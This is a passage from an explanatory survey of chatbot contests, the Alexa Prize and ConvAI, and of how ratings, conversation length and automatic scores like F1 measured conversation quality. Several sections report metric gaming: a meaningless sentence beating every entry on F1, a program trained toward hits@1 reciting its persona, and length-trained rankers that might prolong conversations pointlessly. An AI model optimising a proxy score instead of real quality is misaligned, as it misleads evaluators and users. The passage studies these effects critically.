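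When Serban and colleagues checked the workers' labels, they found that workers often overrated generic replies, which seem acceptable once but become tiresome when a program keeps using them. The team therefore lowered the top label from 5 to 4 for the sub-programs that produced most of these replies, so part of the best ranker's preference for specific replies may come from the team's own judgment.

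The best of MILABOT's six versions won by a margin that just passed a one-sided significance test, but as the best of six, it probably owed some of its score to luck. It scored 3.15, above the semifinal average of 2.92 for all teams but below the finalists' 3.31. MILABOT did not reach the finals. Its official score also included customers' ratings of the weaker versions, so a team that ran a careful experiment during the semifinals risked lowering its score.

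### What Amazon thought worked

After the first contest, Ram and colleagues compared the teams' designs with their ratings. They concluded that "conversational user experience" took the least effort to build and brought the largest gains. Teams that focused on science and neglected user experience were not among the top performers. MILABOT fits this description, since a simple rule did as well as most of its trained rankers.

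But the finding comes from comparing fifteen teams that differed in many other ways, and Ram and colleagues used "user experience" in two senses. They used it for the ways teams made conversations more engaging, such as keeping track of the topics a returning user liked, responding to signs of dissatisfaction and steering the conversation toward news, opinions or games. They also measured it as the average rating from frequent users, which makes a better user experience a higher rating by definition.

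Understanding users still appeared to matter. Ram and colleagues reported that all the top socialbots analyzed language well and that teams with strong language understanding and knowledge made the fewest incorrect or irrelevant replies. Gunrock, the 2018 winner, split long spoken sentences into parts that it could interpret separately. When the speech recognizer had low confidence in a word, Gunrock looked for similar-sounding words that fitted the current topic.

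In 2018 the team behind Alana, a finalist in both years, removed the system's sub-programs one at a time and compared the ratings. Removing the ELIZA-style rules changed the ratings most. Khatri and colleagues concluded that such rules still helped because their replies were coherent, though often uninteresting.

Many teams also used topic-hopping. They led users toward subjects their programs knew well, such as movies, or moved quickly to something unrelated. Khatri and colleagues found that conversations with this behavior had lower ratings and blamed it for reducing customers' satisfaction. Since programs often changed the subject after failing to understand the user, the earlier failure may have lowered the rating. Either way, topic-hopping is hard to explain as a response to the score, but it was an easy way to continue when a program had nothing relevant to say.

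Khatri and colleagues recommended choosing topics that interest the user instead. Their example was Iris, a socialbot that suggested personalized topics, with mixed results. Returning users rated it 4.02 stars on average with these suggestions and 2.80 without them, though only 52 returning users were in the group without suggestions. New users rated it 3.22 with the suggestions and 3.65 without. Across all users, the average was slightly lower with personalization.

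Customers were more tolerant of ignorance than Loebner judges. In feedback on SlugBot in 2017, users generally didn't mind when the program could not answer a question, as long as it made clear that it was unsure, and they preferred this to a poor answer. In 1995, Thomas Whalen had found Loebner judges impatient with "I don't know." A judge trying to identify the machine can use that reply as a clue, while a customer merely goes without an answer. The SlugBot comments did not come from a controlled test, but they suggest that the Alexa Prize removed one incentive to bluff.

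### Offensive replies

Socialbots could offend people because they drew on text that strangers had written online. When a MILABOT user named *Star Wars* as a favorite movie, a Reddit-based sub-program proposed the reply "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby". Another sub-program proposed a rambling apology unrelated to the movie. The response ranker had to keep such replies from reaching users.

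Amazon set rules for sexual and offensive content in addition to using the ratings. If a user brought up sex, the socialbots had to suggest other topics. Amazon also monitored their replies for profanity and other offensive content, and switched off any socialbot that produced it. The team then had to fix the problem, and the socialbot stayed offline for at least six hours. Ram and colleagues say that such incidents remained infrequent, but give no figures.

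Amazon's early filter was a list of forbidden words. In 2017 the company also tested classifiers, which detected profanity well but caught only about 40 percent of insults when set to an accuracy of 93 percent. Insults are harder to detect because they can consist entirely of ordinary words.

For 2018 Amazon built a better classifier for sensitive content and shared it with the teams. Amazon first sorted internet forums by how many of about 800 offensive words they contained. It then used another classifier to pick out comments that were clearly sensitive or clearly harmless, and trained the final classifier on 10 million of each. The final classifier was correct on 96 percent of a test set of Alexa Prize sentences, compared with 81 percent for the word list. It also flagged the statement that Santa Claus is "the most elaborate lie ever told", which contains no forbidden word but could upset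 a child.

Other restrictions led directly to deflection. Early in the first contest, Amazon told teams that socialbots should not state their own opinions on politics or religion. If a user asked MILABOT what it thought of Donald Trump, it could answer "Sometimes, truth is stranger than fiction". Even a program that understood the question would have had to avoid it under this rule. MILABOT's designers had prepared 35 sets of replies for such forbidden topics and for misunderstandings, such as requests to play music.

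The evidence suggests that the rules suppressed edgy replies and that ratings did little to encourage them. Builders in the Loebner Prize had written rude replies on purpose, but Reddit material alone is enough to explain the offensive lines in the Alexa Prize. SlugBot's users disliked negative news and ELIZA's more intimate questions, and preferred stories with a positive tone. MILABOT's training on actual ratings did not reward replies that angered users, so it would have discouraged provocation even if a few users enjoyed it.

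None of these teams tested how mildly rude or shocking replies affected ratings. Researchers could not determine this from the contest's logs either, because Amazon took offending socialbots offline before many customers could rate them.

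## What Alexa Prize ratings and conversation length measured

Amazon wanted long conversations that people enjoyed, and it used star ratings and conversation length as proxies. If both track how good a conversation is, long conversations should usually get high ratings. Three teams found only a weak correlation between length and rating in their own logs.

### Long conversations and high ratings

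Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, studied the 2017 conversations of Alana, their university's finalist. The correlation between rating and length was 0.11, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Fang found 0.15 for Sounding Board. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, expected a strong correlation in about 32,000 conversations with Athena, a socialbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz, but found only 0.134.

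A short calculation shows how weak this is. If both quantities are in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, then:

predicted difference in rating = correlation × difference in length

Athena's conversations averaged 23.7 exchanges, with a standard deviation of about 20. A conversation two standard deviations longer than average has about 64 exchanges, nearly three times the average. Given the correlation of 0.134 between length and rating, its predicted rating is 0.27 standard deviations above average, or a little under 0.4 stars. Length accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

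Walker and colleagues print parts of two conversations that both lasted 41 exchanges, one rated five stars and the other one star. In the five-star conversation, the user talked at some length about Captain Marvel and answered a piece of trivia with "that's pretty funny". In the one-star conversation, Athena asked about Eddie Murphy and then *Black Panther*, and the user answered "no" both times. Athena went on to offer facts about the film's cast and director, and the user twice said "i don't care". Both users were students at the team's university, because the contest's rules did not allow teams to publish customers' conversations. The students may have had reasons to keep talking that a customer at home would not.

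Another weakness of ratings was that most people didn't give one. Fewer than half of Alana's conversations had a rating, and *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that about 20 percent of users gave one. Some ratings came from people who had barely spoken to the socialbot. About 5,000 of Athena's conversations contained only its greeting, and all of them got one star. Alexa had probably started the socialbot by mistake for many of these users, so their ratings reflect that error more than the quality of the conversation.

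Shalyminov and colleagues therefore looked for another sign of enjoyment. They counted the turns in which users said something like "that was interesting" and found that this count had a correlation of 0.67 with conversation length but only 0.11 with rating. The correlation with length is weak evidence that length measures enjoyment, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to make comments of every kind. Negative comments also rose with length, with a correlation of 0.49.

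Fang avoided this problem by calculating each kind of turn's share of the conversation. The number of turns in which users showed no interest in what Sounding Board was telling them had a slightly positive correlation with rating (0.03), but the share of such turns had a negative one (−0.17). The share of turns in which users went along with the conversation without complaint had the highest correlation with rating, at 0.24, which is still weak.

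### Training a ranker on length alone

Every conversation has a length, whether or not the user leaves a rating. Shalyminov and colleagues used this to train a response ranker without any ratings:

1. They removed quizzes and other turns that were not natural conversation, along with conversations of fewer than three turns and the longest 5 percent. Some of the longest had gone on only because users kept repeating themselves.
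2. They converted the remaining lengths to a scale from 0 to 1, kept the conversations above 0.7 and below 0.3, and dropped those in between.
3. They gave every reply the score of the whole conversation it came from.
4. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the reply and the turns just before it. The network also received other information, such as which of Alana's sub-programs had produced the reply.

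The third step treats every reply in a long conversation as a good one, which is clearly false. The team reasoned that with enough data the errors would even out, because good replies would turn up more often in long conversations than in short ones. Training on ratings requires the same assumption, and Fang's results show how rough it is. Paid workers compared passages on the same topic from different conversations and judged which user would have given the higher rating. Their judgments correlated at only 0.05 with the ratings of the whole conversations.

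To test the ranker, the team collected 24,982 replies that users had praised and paired each with a random reply from the data. The ranker had to score the praised reply higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Ranker | Training examples | Share of praised replies chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten formula | None | 0.478 |
| Neural network trained on length | 500,000 | 0.824 |
| Neural network trained on ratings | 500,000 | 0.847 |
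| Neural network trained on length | Up to 1,000,000 | 0.87 |

With equal amounts of data, ratings worked slightly better than conversation length for training a ranker. Length gave better results only because there was more length data, which still matters to a team with few ratings, as MILABOT's designers had been. Shalyminov and colleagues concluded that length was a good enough training signal.

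The test was easier than the ranker's real job. A random reply often has nothing to do with what the user just said, whereas Alana's sub-programs all generated replies for the same user. The network's input also included the source of each reply, so it could have done well by favoring whichever sub-programs users praised most. The test used recorded conversations, so it can't show whether the ranker would improve new ones.

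A ranker trained on length may also learn to prolong conversations in ways that users don't enjoy. Shalyminov and colleagues acknowledged that misunderstandings and corrections make some conversations longer, and Fang warned that judging by length alone could encourage redundant replies. Excluding the longest conversations from the training data removes the worst cases, but training would still reward a reply that wastes two turns in a conversation of ordinary length.

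### Why length was easier to predict

Walker and colleagues wanted a model that could estimate how well a conversation was going, so that a socialbot could use the estimate to choose its next move. They tried to predict both ratings and conversation length, and measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Their best R² was .136 for ratings and .865 for length, even with only features that any socialbot would have. They suggested that length might therefore be the more reliable measure for training.

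A measure can be easy to predict and still be a bad one. For example, a program can count the letters in a transcript exactly, but maximizing that count wouldn't make a chatbot better. Ratings may be hard to predict because they are noisy, or because they depend on things the transcript leaves out, such as what users expected or how badly the speech recognizer garbled their words. In the second case, ratings could still be the better measure of satisfaction.

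Walker and colleagues' stronger argument was that customers were volunteers and would talk at length only if engaged. This argument doesn't depend on R². It is plausible for many conversations, though a user may also keep talking because the program still hasn't understood what they want.

The high R² for length may be partly an artifact, since a model can predict length easily if its features already contain it. The team tried to avoid this by using shares and medians instead of counts, but a share can still reveal the length. Something that happens exactly once, such as the user stating their name, makes up a tenth of a conversation with ten exchanges and a fortieth of one with forty. The median number of exchanges per topic, a feature specific to Athena, is even more closely tied to length, since in a conversation with a single topic it is almost the same as the total.

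The results fit this suspicion. With the general features, a model limited to straight-line relations had an R² of .179, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached .862. A leak would produce this kind of gap. If something happens once in a conversation, the conversation's length is one divided by that thing's share, which is a curved relation. But genuine influences on length could also have a curved relation to it. The team also removed features one at a time or in small groups, and the R² of a single decision tree fell at most from .819 to .743. That doesn't rule out a leak, because the remaining features could carry the same information.

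Another of the team's experiments is a better check because the models saw only the first ten exchanges, and shares calculated from ten exchanges can't reveal whether a conversation lasted for twenty or sixty. The random forest's R² for predicting length to within about ten exchanges was .283, compared with .918 for exact length when it had features from the whole conversation, including those specific to Athena. Some of this drop is expected because the model had less information, but .283 is a fairer guide to how well a socialbot could predict early on whether a user would stay.

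### Predicting ratings

Other teams also tried to predict what rating a user would give, and none got very far.

| Study | Socialbots | Rated conversations | Correlation of predicted with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Entrants in the 2017 contest | About 60,000 | 0.35 |
| Fang | Sounding Board | 68,453 | 0.32 |
| Walker and colleagues | Athena | 32,235 | 0.37 |
| Conforto-López and colleagues | One entrant in the fifth contest | About 13,000 | 0.40 |

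The most recent attempt is *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026), presented at IWSDS, a workshop on spoken dialogue systems. The researchers excluded very short conversations, whose ratings tended toward the extremes, and tested their models on about 1,300 held-out conversations.

The researchers first had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rate the conversations using a written description of each star rating. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with the users' own. It gave mostly twos and threes and never a five, perhaps because it compared the socialbot with better chatbots. Training it on users' ratings raised the correlation to 0.26.

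A much simpler method did better, reaching a correlation of 0.31 with the ratings. It used the length of each conversation and another language model's answers to six yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the user was angry or the program was stuck in a loop. Adding a model that had learned to score individual replies gave the best correlation, 0.40, which accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in ratings.

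These were small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. Nobody knows how much better, because each conversation was rated only once, by the person who took part. If that person might have given it two stars on one day and four on another, no method can predict the rating exactly. Venkatesh and colleagues found little agreement between users, and thought one user might give five stars to a funny socialbot that another would mark down for knowing too little.

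### Averages over many users

Ratings this noisy can still rank socialbots well, because the noise shrinks when many people's ratings go into an average:

uncertainty of the average = standard deviation of single ratings ÷ √(number of ratings)

Individual ratings in 2017 had a standard deviation of about 1.5 stars, so an average of 100 ratings is uncertain by about 0.15 stars, and an average of 2,500 by about 0.03. With 2,500 ratings each, a difference of 0.13 stars between two socialbots is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it barely helps predict how the next user will rate either one.

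The best evidence that the average ratings were reliable is the correlation of 0.93 that Ram and colleagues report between the customers' and the Amazon employees' rankings of the fifteen socialbots. The rankings matched even though Amazon asked the employees a somewhat different question, which was how coherent and engaging the conversation was.

Length also correlates more strongly with ratings in averages than in single conversations, where the correlation is 0.11 to 0.15. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.575 between average length and average rating across the fifteen socialbots over one month. Venkatesh and colleagues report 0.81 for median duration. The correlations are higher because averaging removes most of the differences between users, such as how talkative they are or how generously they rate.

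These correlations show that socialbots with higher ratings tended to have longer conversations, not that lengthening a conversation raises its rating. Socialbots that made fewer errors had higher ratings, and fewer errors could easily lead to longer conversations too. Guo and colleagues found that the length of uninterrupted stretches on one topic correlated with ratings more strongly (0.707) than total conversation length did (0.575). With only fifteen socialbots, however, the 0.575 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the difference between the two measures could be due to chance.

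Even a reliable average rating can fail to reflect a fault that individual users can't notice. Guo and colleagues counted the different topic words that each of the six highest-rated socialbots used across all its conversations. One used only 904, each about 21 times on average, while another used 3,022, each about nine times. The more repetitive socialbot had the slightly higher rating, 3.13 stars against 3.06. Because socialbots were assigned at random, customers seldom talked to the same one often enough to notice that it repeated itself. The same was true of the employees, so their agreement with the customers doesn't show that the ratings reflected this repetition.

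### A better ranker raised both scores

The Athena team used average ratings to guide its work. *Athena* (2020) attributes a rise in the average from 3.3 to 3.6 that spring to a series of changes, including smoother topic transitions and a more empathetic opening. A before-and-after comparison like this can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who was using the socialbot.

The team also gave each component the average rating of the conversations to which it had contributed. The component that deflected inappropriate or controversial topics had a low average, 3.37, while the best component had 3.86. The designers suspected that refusing lowered the rating when users wanted to talk about those topics, but users who raise such topics may also be harder to please.

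The team combined the two scores to choose topics. One of its formulas multiplied the number of exchanges on a topic by the rating of the whole conversation, then summed the results over all conversations. Movies scored highest, although this sum also favors topics that come up often.

Stronger evidence came from a live experiment in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, in which Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023) replaced Athena's handwritten ranking rules with a trained ranker. The old rules were mainly meant to keep the conversation on topic. The new ranker was trained on team members' judgments rather than on conversation lengths or ratings. Team members read about 2,100 moments from real conversations and marked which of the available replies they would say next. In 19 percent of the moments sampled by topic, they found no good reply. On 89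 held-out moments, the new ranker's first choice was a reply the readers had approved 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the old rules.

The team then ran both versions with Alexa customers, in 6,358 conversations.

| | Old rules | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.77 |
| Average length in turns | 15.02 | 24.77 |
| Median length in turns | 10 | 19 |

People had judged the new ranker's choices to be better replies, and both average scores rose by a statistically significant amount when customers heard them. This is the best evidence that the two scores responded to quality.

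However, the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The new ranker was used only from Athena's fourth turn, and only when there was more than one reply to choose from. The team left out conversations that ended before that turn, but for the new version it also left out those in which the ranker never made a choice. Longer conversations gave the ranker more chances to make one, so this filter favored them. It may also have inflated the rating gain. In Walker and colleagues' data, a difference of almost ten exchanges is associated with about 0.09 stars, and the whole gain was 0.13. Counting every conversation assigned to each version, including those in which the new ranker never had a choice to make, would have removed this bias.

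## The ConvAI contests and automatic scores, 2017 to 2020

Alexa Prize teams could collect thousands of ratings from Amazon's customers, but the researchers who ran the Conversational Intelligence Challenge, or ConvAI, had to find people willing to talk to the entries. In the second contest, they used software to choose which entries people would talk to.

### Discussing a paragraph, 2017

In the first contest, a volunteer and a partner received the same paragraph from a news or encyclopedia article and discussed it by text message. *The RLLChatbot* (2018), a paper about one of the entries, explains that volunteers did not know at first whether the partner was a program or another person. The contest did not ask them to guess. They could vote individual replies up or down, and at the end they rated the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement.

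Dinan and colleagues count ten programs, more than 1,500 volunteers and over 4,000 conversations. The best program scored about 2.75 for quality, while people scored 3.8. The task bored some volunteers, which may have lowered everyone's scores.

Two programs shared first place. Yusupov and Kuratov (2018) report in *NIPS Conversational Intelligence Challenge 2017 Winner System* that their own program, bot#1337 from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, averaged 2.78 over 68 conversations, and Poetwannabe, from the University of Wrocław, averaged 2.62 over 53. If single ratings varied as much as in the Alexa Prize, by about 1.5 points, the 0.16-point difference between the averages is uncertain by about 0.27, so a tie was a fair result.

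Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Talker Ensemble* how they designed Poetwannabe. The contest required only high conversation quality, as judged by people, so they were free to decide the program's purpose. They chose to help users understand the article and accepted that the program would be "easy to tell apart from a human", which would have ruined its chances in the Loebner Prize.

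Poetwannabe consists of a dozen sub-programs called talkers, each of which proposes a reply with a confidence score. The talkers then receive one another's proposals and can extend their own, for example by adding a related fact to an answer. The program sends the reply with the highest score. The team adjusted the scores on sample conversations so that each talker would score highest on the kind of message it was meant for.

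Several talkers came from conversations in the preliminary round. Users had often asked for definitions or a summary of the article, and some had tested the program with sums or greetings in other languages. The team wrote a talker for each, so in this case preparing for the raters mostly meant giving users something they had asked for.

The team also built a talker with about 50,000 quotations, because quotations "could be blindly put into the conversation and still fit in". In one sample conversation, a user asks whether the program is sure of an answer. It replies that there is only one thing in life you can be sure of. The user asks whether that is death or taxes, and the program answers with a quotation about cutting taxes in wartime. Joseph Weintraub's program had used its store of sayings in much the same way.

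Yusupov and Kuratov's program had come second in the first round with 2.31. After reading the conversations from that round, they added a summarizer, an opening that mentioned the article's topic, and the rules of A.L.I.C.E., which had won the Loebner Prize. The program also sent a message if the user stayed silent. Its score rose to 2.78 in the finals, but the additions may not explain the whole gain because the conversations in the two rounds were different.

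In one quiz, it asked a user how many of a set of mathematical treatises had survived, rejected the answer "3", and hinted that the answer began with "thr". Yusupov and Kuratov found that casual-chat components had produced 71 percent of the replies in five-star conversations in the finals and 64 percent in one-star ones, so the amount of chat was a poor guide to whether users had liked it.

### Small talk with an invented biography

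For 2018 the organizers replaced discussion of an article with small talk between strangers. They used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018). Paid online workers wrote 1,155 short biographies of at least five sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly assigned character, and tried to get to know each other. In an early trial, workers talked too much about themselves, so the researchers told them to both ask and answer questions. Software rejected messages that copied sentences from the biography.

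ConvAI2 programs also had to keep to a persona, but the organizers assigned it, whereas builders in the Loebner Prize could choose one to suit their program.

Twenty-three teams entered, too many for people to assess, so the organizers first tested the programs automatically on 1,015 unpublished conversations between people. Software gave each program a conversation up to some point and used three scores to compare the program's output with what the person had said next.

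Perplexity measures how well a program predicts the person's words. If the real reply has m words and the program gave the i-th word the probability pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the program's word predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words.

Hits@1 measures how often the program picks the real reply from a list of 20. The other 19 are random replies from the collection, so guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

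The third score, F1, measures how many words the program's own reply shares with the real one. Precision is the share of the program's words that occur in the real reply, and recall is the share of the real reply's words that occur in the program's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose someone asks about pets, and the recorded answer is "yes i have three cats". A program that answers "i have two dogs" matches two words, "i" and "have". Its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/5, so its F1 is 0.44. The answer "sadly my landlord forbids them" makes just as much sense but scores zero, because it shares no words with the only recorded answer.

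### "i am you to do and your is like"

Dinan and colleagues found that a program could beat every entry on F1 by always sending the same meaningless sentence, "i am you to do and your is like", which they had built from frequent words in the training conversations. The program scored 19.6 percent on the hidden test, and the best entry, from the company Hugging Face, scored 19.5 percent. On the data that teams could use to check their programs, the scores were 20.5 and 19.1 percent.

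The pet example shows how this is possible. The meaningless sentence shares only the word "i" with the recorded answer, so its F1 is 0.14. That is poor but still higher than the landlord reply's zero, and over thousands of replies a few very common words will match often enough. The organizers invented the sentence themselves, so it proves that F1 was easy to exploit but doesn't show that any team did so.

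F1 still affected who reached the final, because the organizers ranked each team by its best position on any of the three scores. The ADAPT Centre qualified by coming second on F1, and Lost in Conversation qualified by coming third, although it came only eighth on hits@1.

In the final round, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chatted with each program for four to six turns, then rated from 1 to 4 how much they had enjoyed the conversation. They also had to pick which of two biographies was the program's. The organizers collected 100 evaluations per program.

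| Program | Perplexity | Hits@1, % | F1, % | Enjoyment, 1–4 | Biography identified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 | 90 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 | 98 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 | 79 |
| Organizers' baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 | 76 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 | 93 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 | 46 |
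| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 | 93 |
| People | – | – | – | 3.48 | 96 |

Hugging Face had won all three automatic scores but finished behind Lost in Conversation in the human evaluation, by a statistically significant margin. The ADAPT Centre's program had the second-best F1 but came last with the human judges. It told one worker "i love scuba diving yesterday". The organizers' baseline, which chose its replies from existing ones, had the lowest F1, yet people enjoyed it more than three of the finalists.

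These are too few programs to measure how well the automatic scores track enjoyment, as Dinan and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that an untrained program would do badly on all three scores, so the scores separate very bad programs from decent ones. The scores are less reliable for ranking the decent ones.

### Why people preferred Lost in Conversation

To find out what had gone wrong for Hugging Face, the organizers had two people read a sample of both programs' conversations without knowing which was which. Both readers preferred Lost in Conversation, and a common complaint about Hugging Face's program was that it asked too many questions. In one conversation it asked "do you have any pets? do you have pets?" In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so 12 times.

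None of the automatic scores could detect this habit. Each rated one reply at a time, and for hits@1 the earlier turns were written by two people, not by the program. A question may be a likely next line at almost every point in a first meeting, but a partner who has just answered four questions may be tired of them.

Repetition explains the reversal less well. By the organizers' counts, Hugging Face's program repeated itself less than the winner, Lost in Conversation, and 97 percent of its replies were unique across all its conversations, compared with 86 percent for the winner. But the counts covered only exact repetition, so they missed cases like "i like watching horror" followed by "i love watching scary movies". The workers, like Alexa customers, also could not notice when a program reused lines with other people.

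Reciting the biography may have mattered more. Dinan and colleagues often saw programs repeat its sentences almost word for word, which makes the character easy to identify but the conversation dull. Workers identified the character played by Hugging Face's program 98 percent of the time, slightly more often than a human player's.

*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), Hugging Face's own account of its system, shows how training could encourage this. The team trained the network partly to tell the real next reply from random ones, the same task that hits@1 measures. In conversation, the program ranked its candidate replies partly by how well they scored on this task. When the team gave this score more weight, the replies stuck more closely to the biography and became less varied.

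This is probably because the random replies came from conversations about other characters, so a mention of the right biography is a strong clue to the real reply. The team blocked direct copying, which the rules forbade. It published no figures for the effect and did not test whether a lower weight would have pleased the workers more. There is good reason to think that training for hits@1 changed the program's style, but not enough evidence to say that this is why Hugging Face lost the prize.

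### Volunteers and paid workers

The organizers had also let volunteers talk to the programs on Facebook Messenger and Telegram, which is closer to how people use chatbots in daily life. The volunteers had fewer long and coherent conversations than the paid workers and tended to give lower ratings. Payment may not fully explain the lower ratings, since the volunteers used a five-point scale and the workers a four-point one.

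Many volunteers typed nonsense or insults, or ignored the instructions. One kept saying "Bye", got the reply "What video games?" and gave the program 5 out of 5. Another had a sensible conversation about dogs and gave the program 4. The organizers had no systematic way to separate the sensible conversations from the others, so they threw out all of the volunteers' results.

The prize therefore depended entirely on ratings from people paid to follow the instructions. This made the ratings more reliable, but programs got no credit for coping with rude or bored users.

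Dinan and colleagues defended the automatic round on the grounds that they could not have chosen finalists without it. A smaller contest can do without one. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024) reports that live human evaluation of the workshop's entries and several public chatbots took only a couple of weeks, though the organizers hoped for more participants in future.

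### Changing one habit at a time

The complaint about questions came from comparing two programs that differed in many ways. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) could test it because the study changed particular behaviors in a single neural network trained on PersonaChat. More than 100 paid workers rated each of 28 versions after six turns of conversation.

They controlled questions by labeling the training examples and training the network to produce a chosen proportion of replies with a question mark. They controlled repetition without changing the network, by lowering the score of any candidate word that would repeat a phrase it had already used.

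Reducing repetition helped most. In the original version, 47 percent of two-word sequences had appeared in the program's earlier replies, compared with about 5 percent in human conversations. The new version cut this to below 1 percent, and enjoyment, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters, rose from 2.29 to 2.82 on the four-point scale, compared with 3.04 for people.

See and colleagues calculated that the original version's automatic scores would have been good enough for fourth place in ConvAI2's first round. The improvement would not have changed the perplexity score, because perplexity depends on the probabilities the network assigns to words, not on how the program then chooses among them.

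The results for questions were less clear:

| Replies containing a question, % | Enjoyment, 1–4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.84 |
| 17 | 2.88 |
| 49 | 2.88 |
| 66 | 2.99 |
| 80 | 2.87 |
| 99.5 | 2.74 |

The best version asked a question in about two-thirds of its replies, more than twice the human rate of 29 percent. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, only 12 percent of workers said the program asked too many. Each average is uncertain by about 0.1, so much of the variation in the table could be due to chance.

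So the number of questions alone probably doesn't explain why Hugging Face finished 0.43 points behind the winner. The quality of the questions may have mattered more. See and colleagues' versions had controls against repetition, whereas Hugging Face's program could ask the same thing twice in one message. Dinan and colleagues had suggested that questions do the most harm when they don't fit what came before. Both studies also told people to get to know each other, and See and colleagues warn that constant questions might annoy people more in ordinary life.

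Repetition control had also reduced the share of replies containing questions from 81 to 50 percent. But the version that asked questions almost constantly still scored 2.74, well above the original's 2.29, so fewer questions can't account for most of the gain from repetition control.

See and colleagues also made the program use rarer words to get more specific replies. Enjoyment rose to 2.96 when the words were about as rare as in human conversations. When pushed to use even rarer words, the program told someone studying law "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Enjoyment fell to 2.39 at the most extreme setting that workers rated.

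The most enjoyable version scored 2.99 for enjoyment, very close to the 3.04 for people, but 2.35 for how human it seemed, against 3.35 for people. Luck may have raised its enjoyment score, since it was the best of 28 versions, but the gap between the two measures is far too large to be explained that way. A contest scored on enjoyment can therefore have a different winner from one scored on how human the partner seemed.

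### Questions that have to be useful

The third contest, in 2020, replaced small talk with the task of asking clarifying questions. As *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes it, a user makes a request that may be ambiguous, such as "What is Fickle Creek Farm". The program first rates how much the request needs clarifying, on a scale from 1 to 4. It then picks a question from a prepared list, such as whether the user wants to know where the farm is.

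Software added the program's question and a recorded answer to the user's original request, searched a collection of documents, and checked whether the results improved. In earlier contests a counter-question could hide a program's lack of an answer, but here it earned credit only if the user's answer improved the search results.

In a second stage, people were to talk to the best programs and rate each reply for relevance and naturalness. The organizers wanted the naturalness rating because a relevant question can still be tiresome. Someone who asks about Zurich zoo, for example, does not want the program to ask about one possible topic after another, from the opening hours to the number of elephants.

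Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, tested several trained systems on this task. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on how relevant the top three documents are. Never asking a question scored 0.113, while always asking the least useful one scored 0.010. The best trained system scored 0.127 and a perfect choice of questions would have scored 0.211, so training achieved only about 13 percent of the possible gain over never asking.

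Aliannejadi and colleagues also compared two systems in longer conversations. People preferred the one with the higher automatic score, which the researchers took as a sign that the score approximates true quality. But people chose that system's clarifying questions in only 56 percent of judgments, over 120 pairs of conversations, and comparing only two systems can't show whether the score would rank a whole field of entrants correctly.

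## The Alexa Prize from 2019 to 2023

After 2018, Amazon ran the Alexa Prize for socialbots three more times, with finals in 2020, 2021 and 2023. According to Amazon Science's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020), a socialbot met the grand challenge if the judges gave it a composite score of at least 4.0 and found that at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Because this rule counted conversations instead of averaging their lengths, one very long conversation could not make up for several short ones. The first team to succeed would win a $1 million research grant for its university.

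### Three contests without a grand prize

The ordinary prizes depended much less on length. Under Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the fifth contest, judges rated the conversations in the final from one to five on factors such as relevance, coherence and interest. The team with the highest composite score won $250,000, and length was used only to break ties. So only a team that thought it could win the grand prize had a direct reason to make its conversations longer.

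Customer ratings still helped decide who reached the final. In 2023 the two socialbots with the highest average ratings over the last 14 days of the semifinals qualified, and Amazon could add up to three others. Amazon could also limit how many jokes or quiz questions a socialbot offered in a row, and disregard ratings from conversations that exceeded the limit. A team that revived the games of 2017 therefore risked losing the ratings those games earned.

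Amazon's reports give the best customer figures from just before each final:

| Final | Winner | Best seven-day average rating | Length exceeded by one conversation in ten (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.71 | 14:19 |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.56 | 12:07 |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | 3.50 | 9:08 |

The target applied to conversations in the final, with people Amazon had chosen, so the evidence of whether anyone met it comes from the prizes rather than from customers' figures. *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* reports that no socialbot had reached the target by 2020. Amazon still offered the $1 million in the fifth contest, but *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023) lists only the ordinary awards and a new prize for scientific work,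 so the grand prize went unclaimed.

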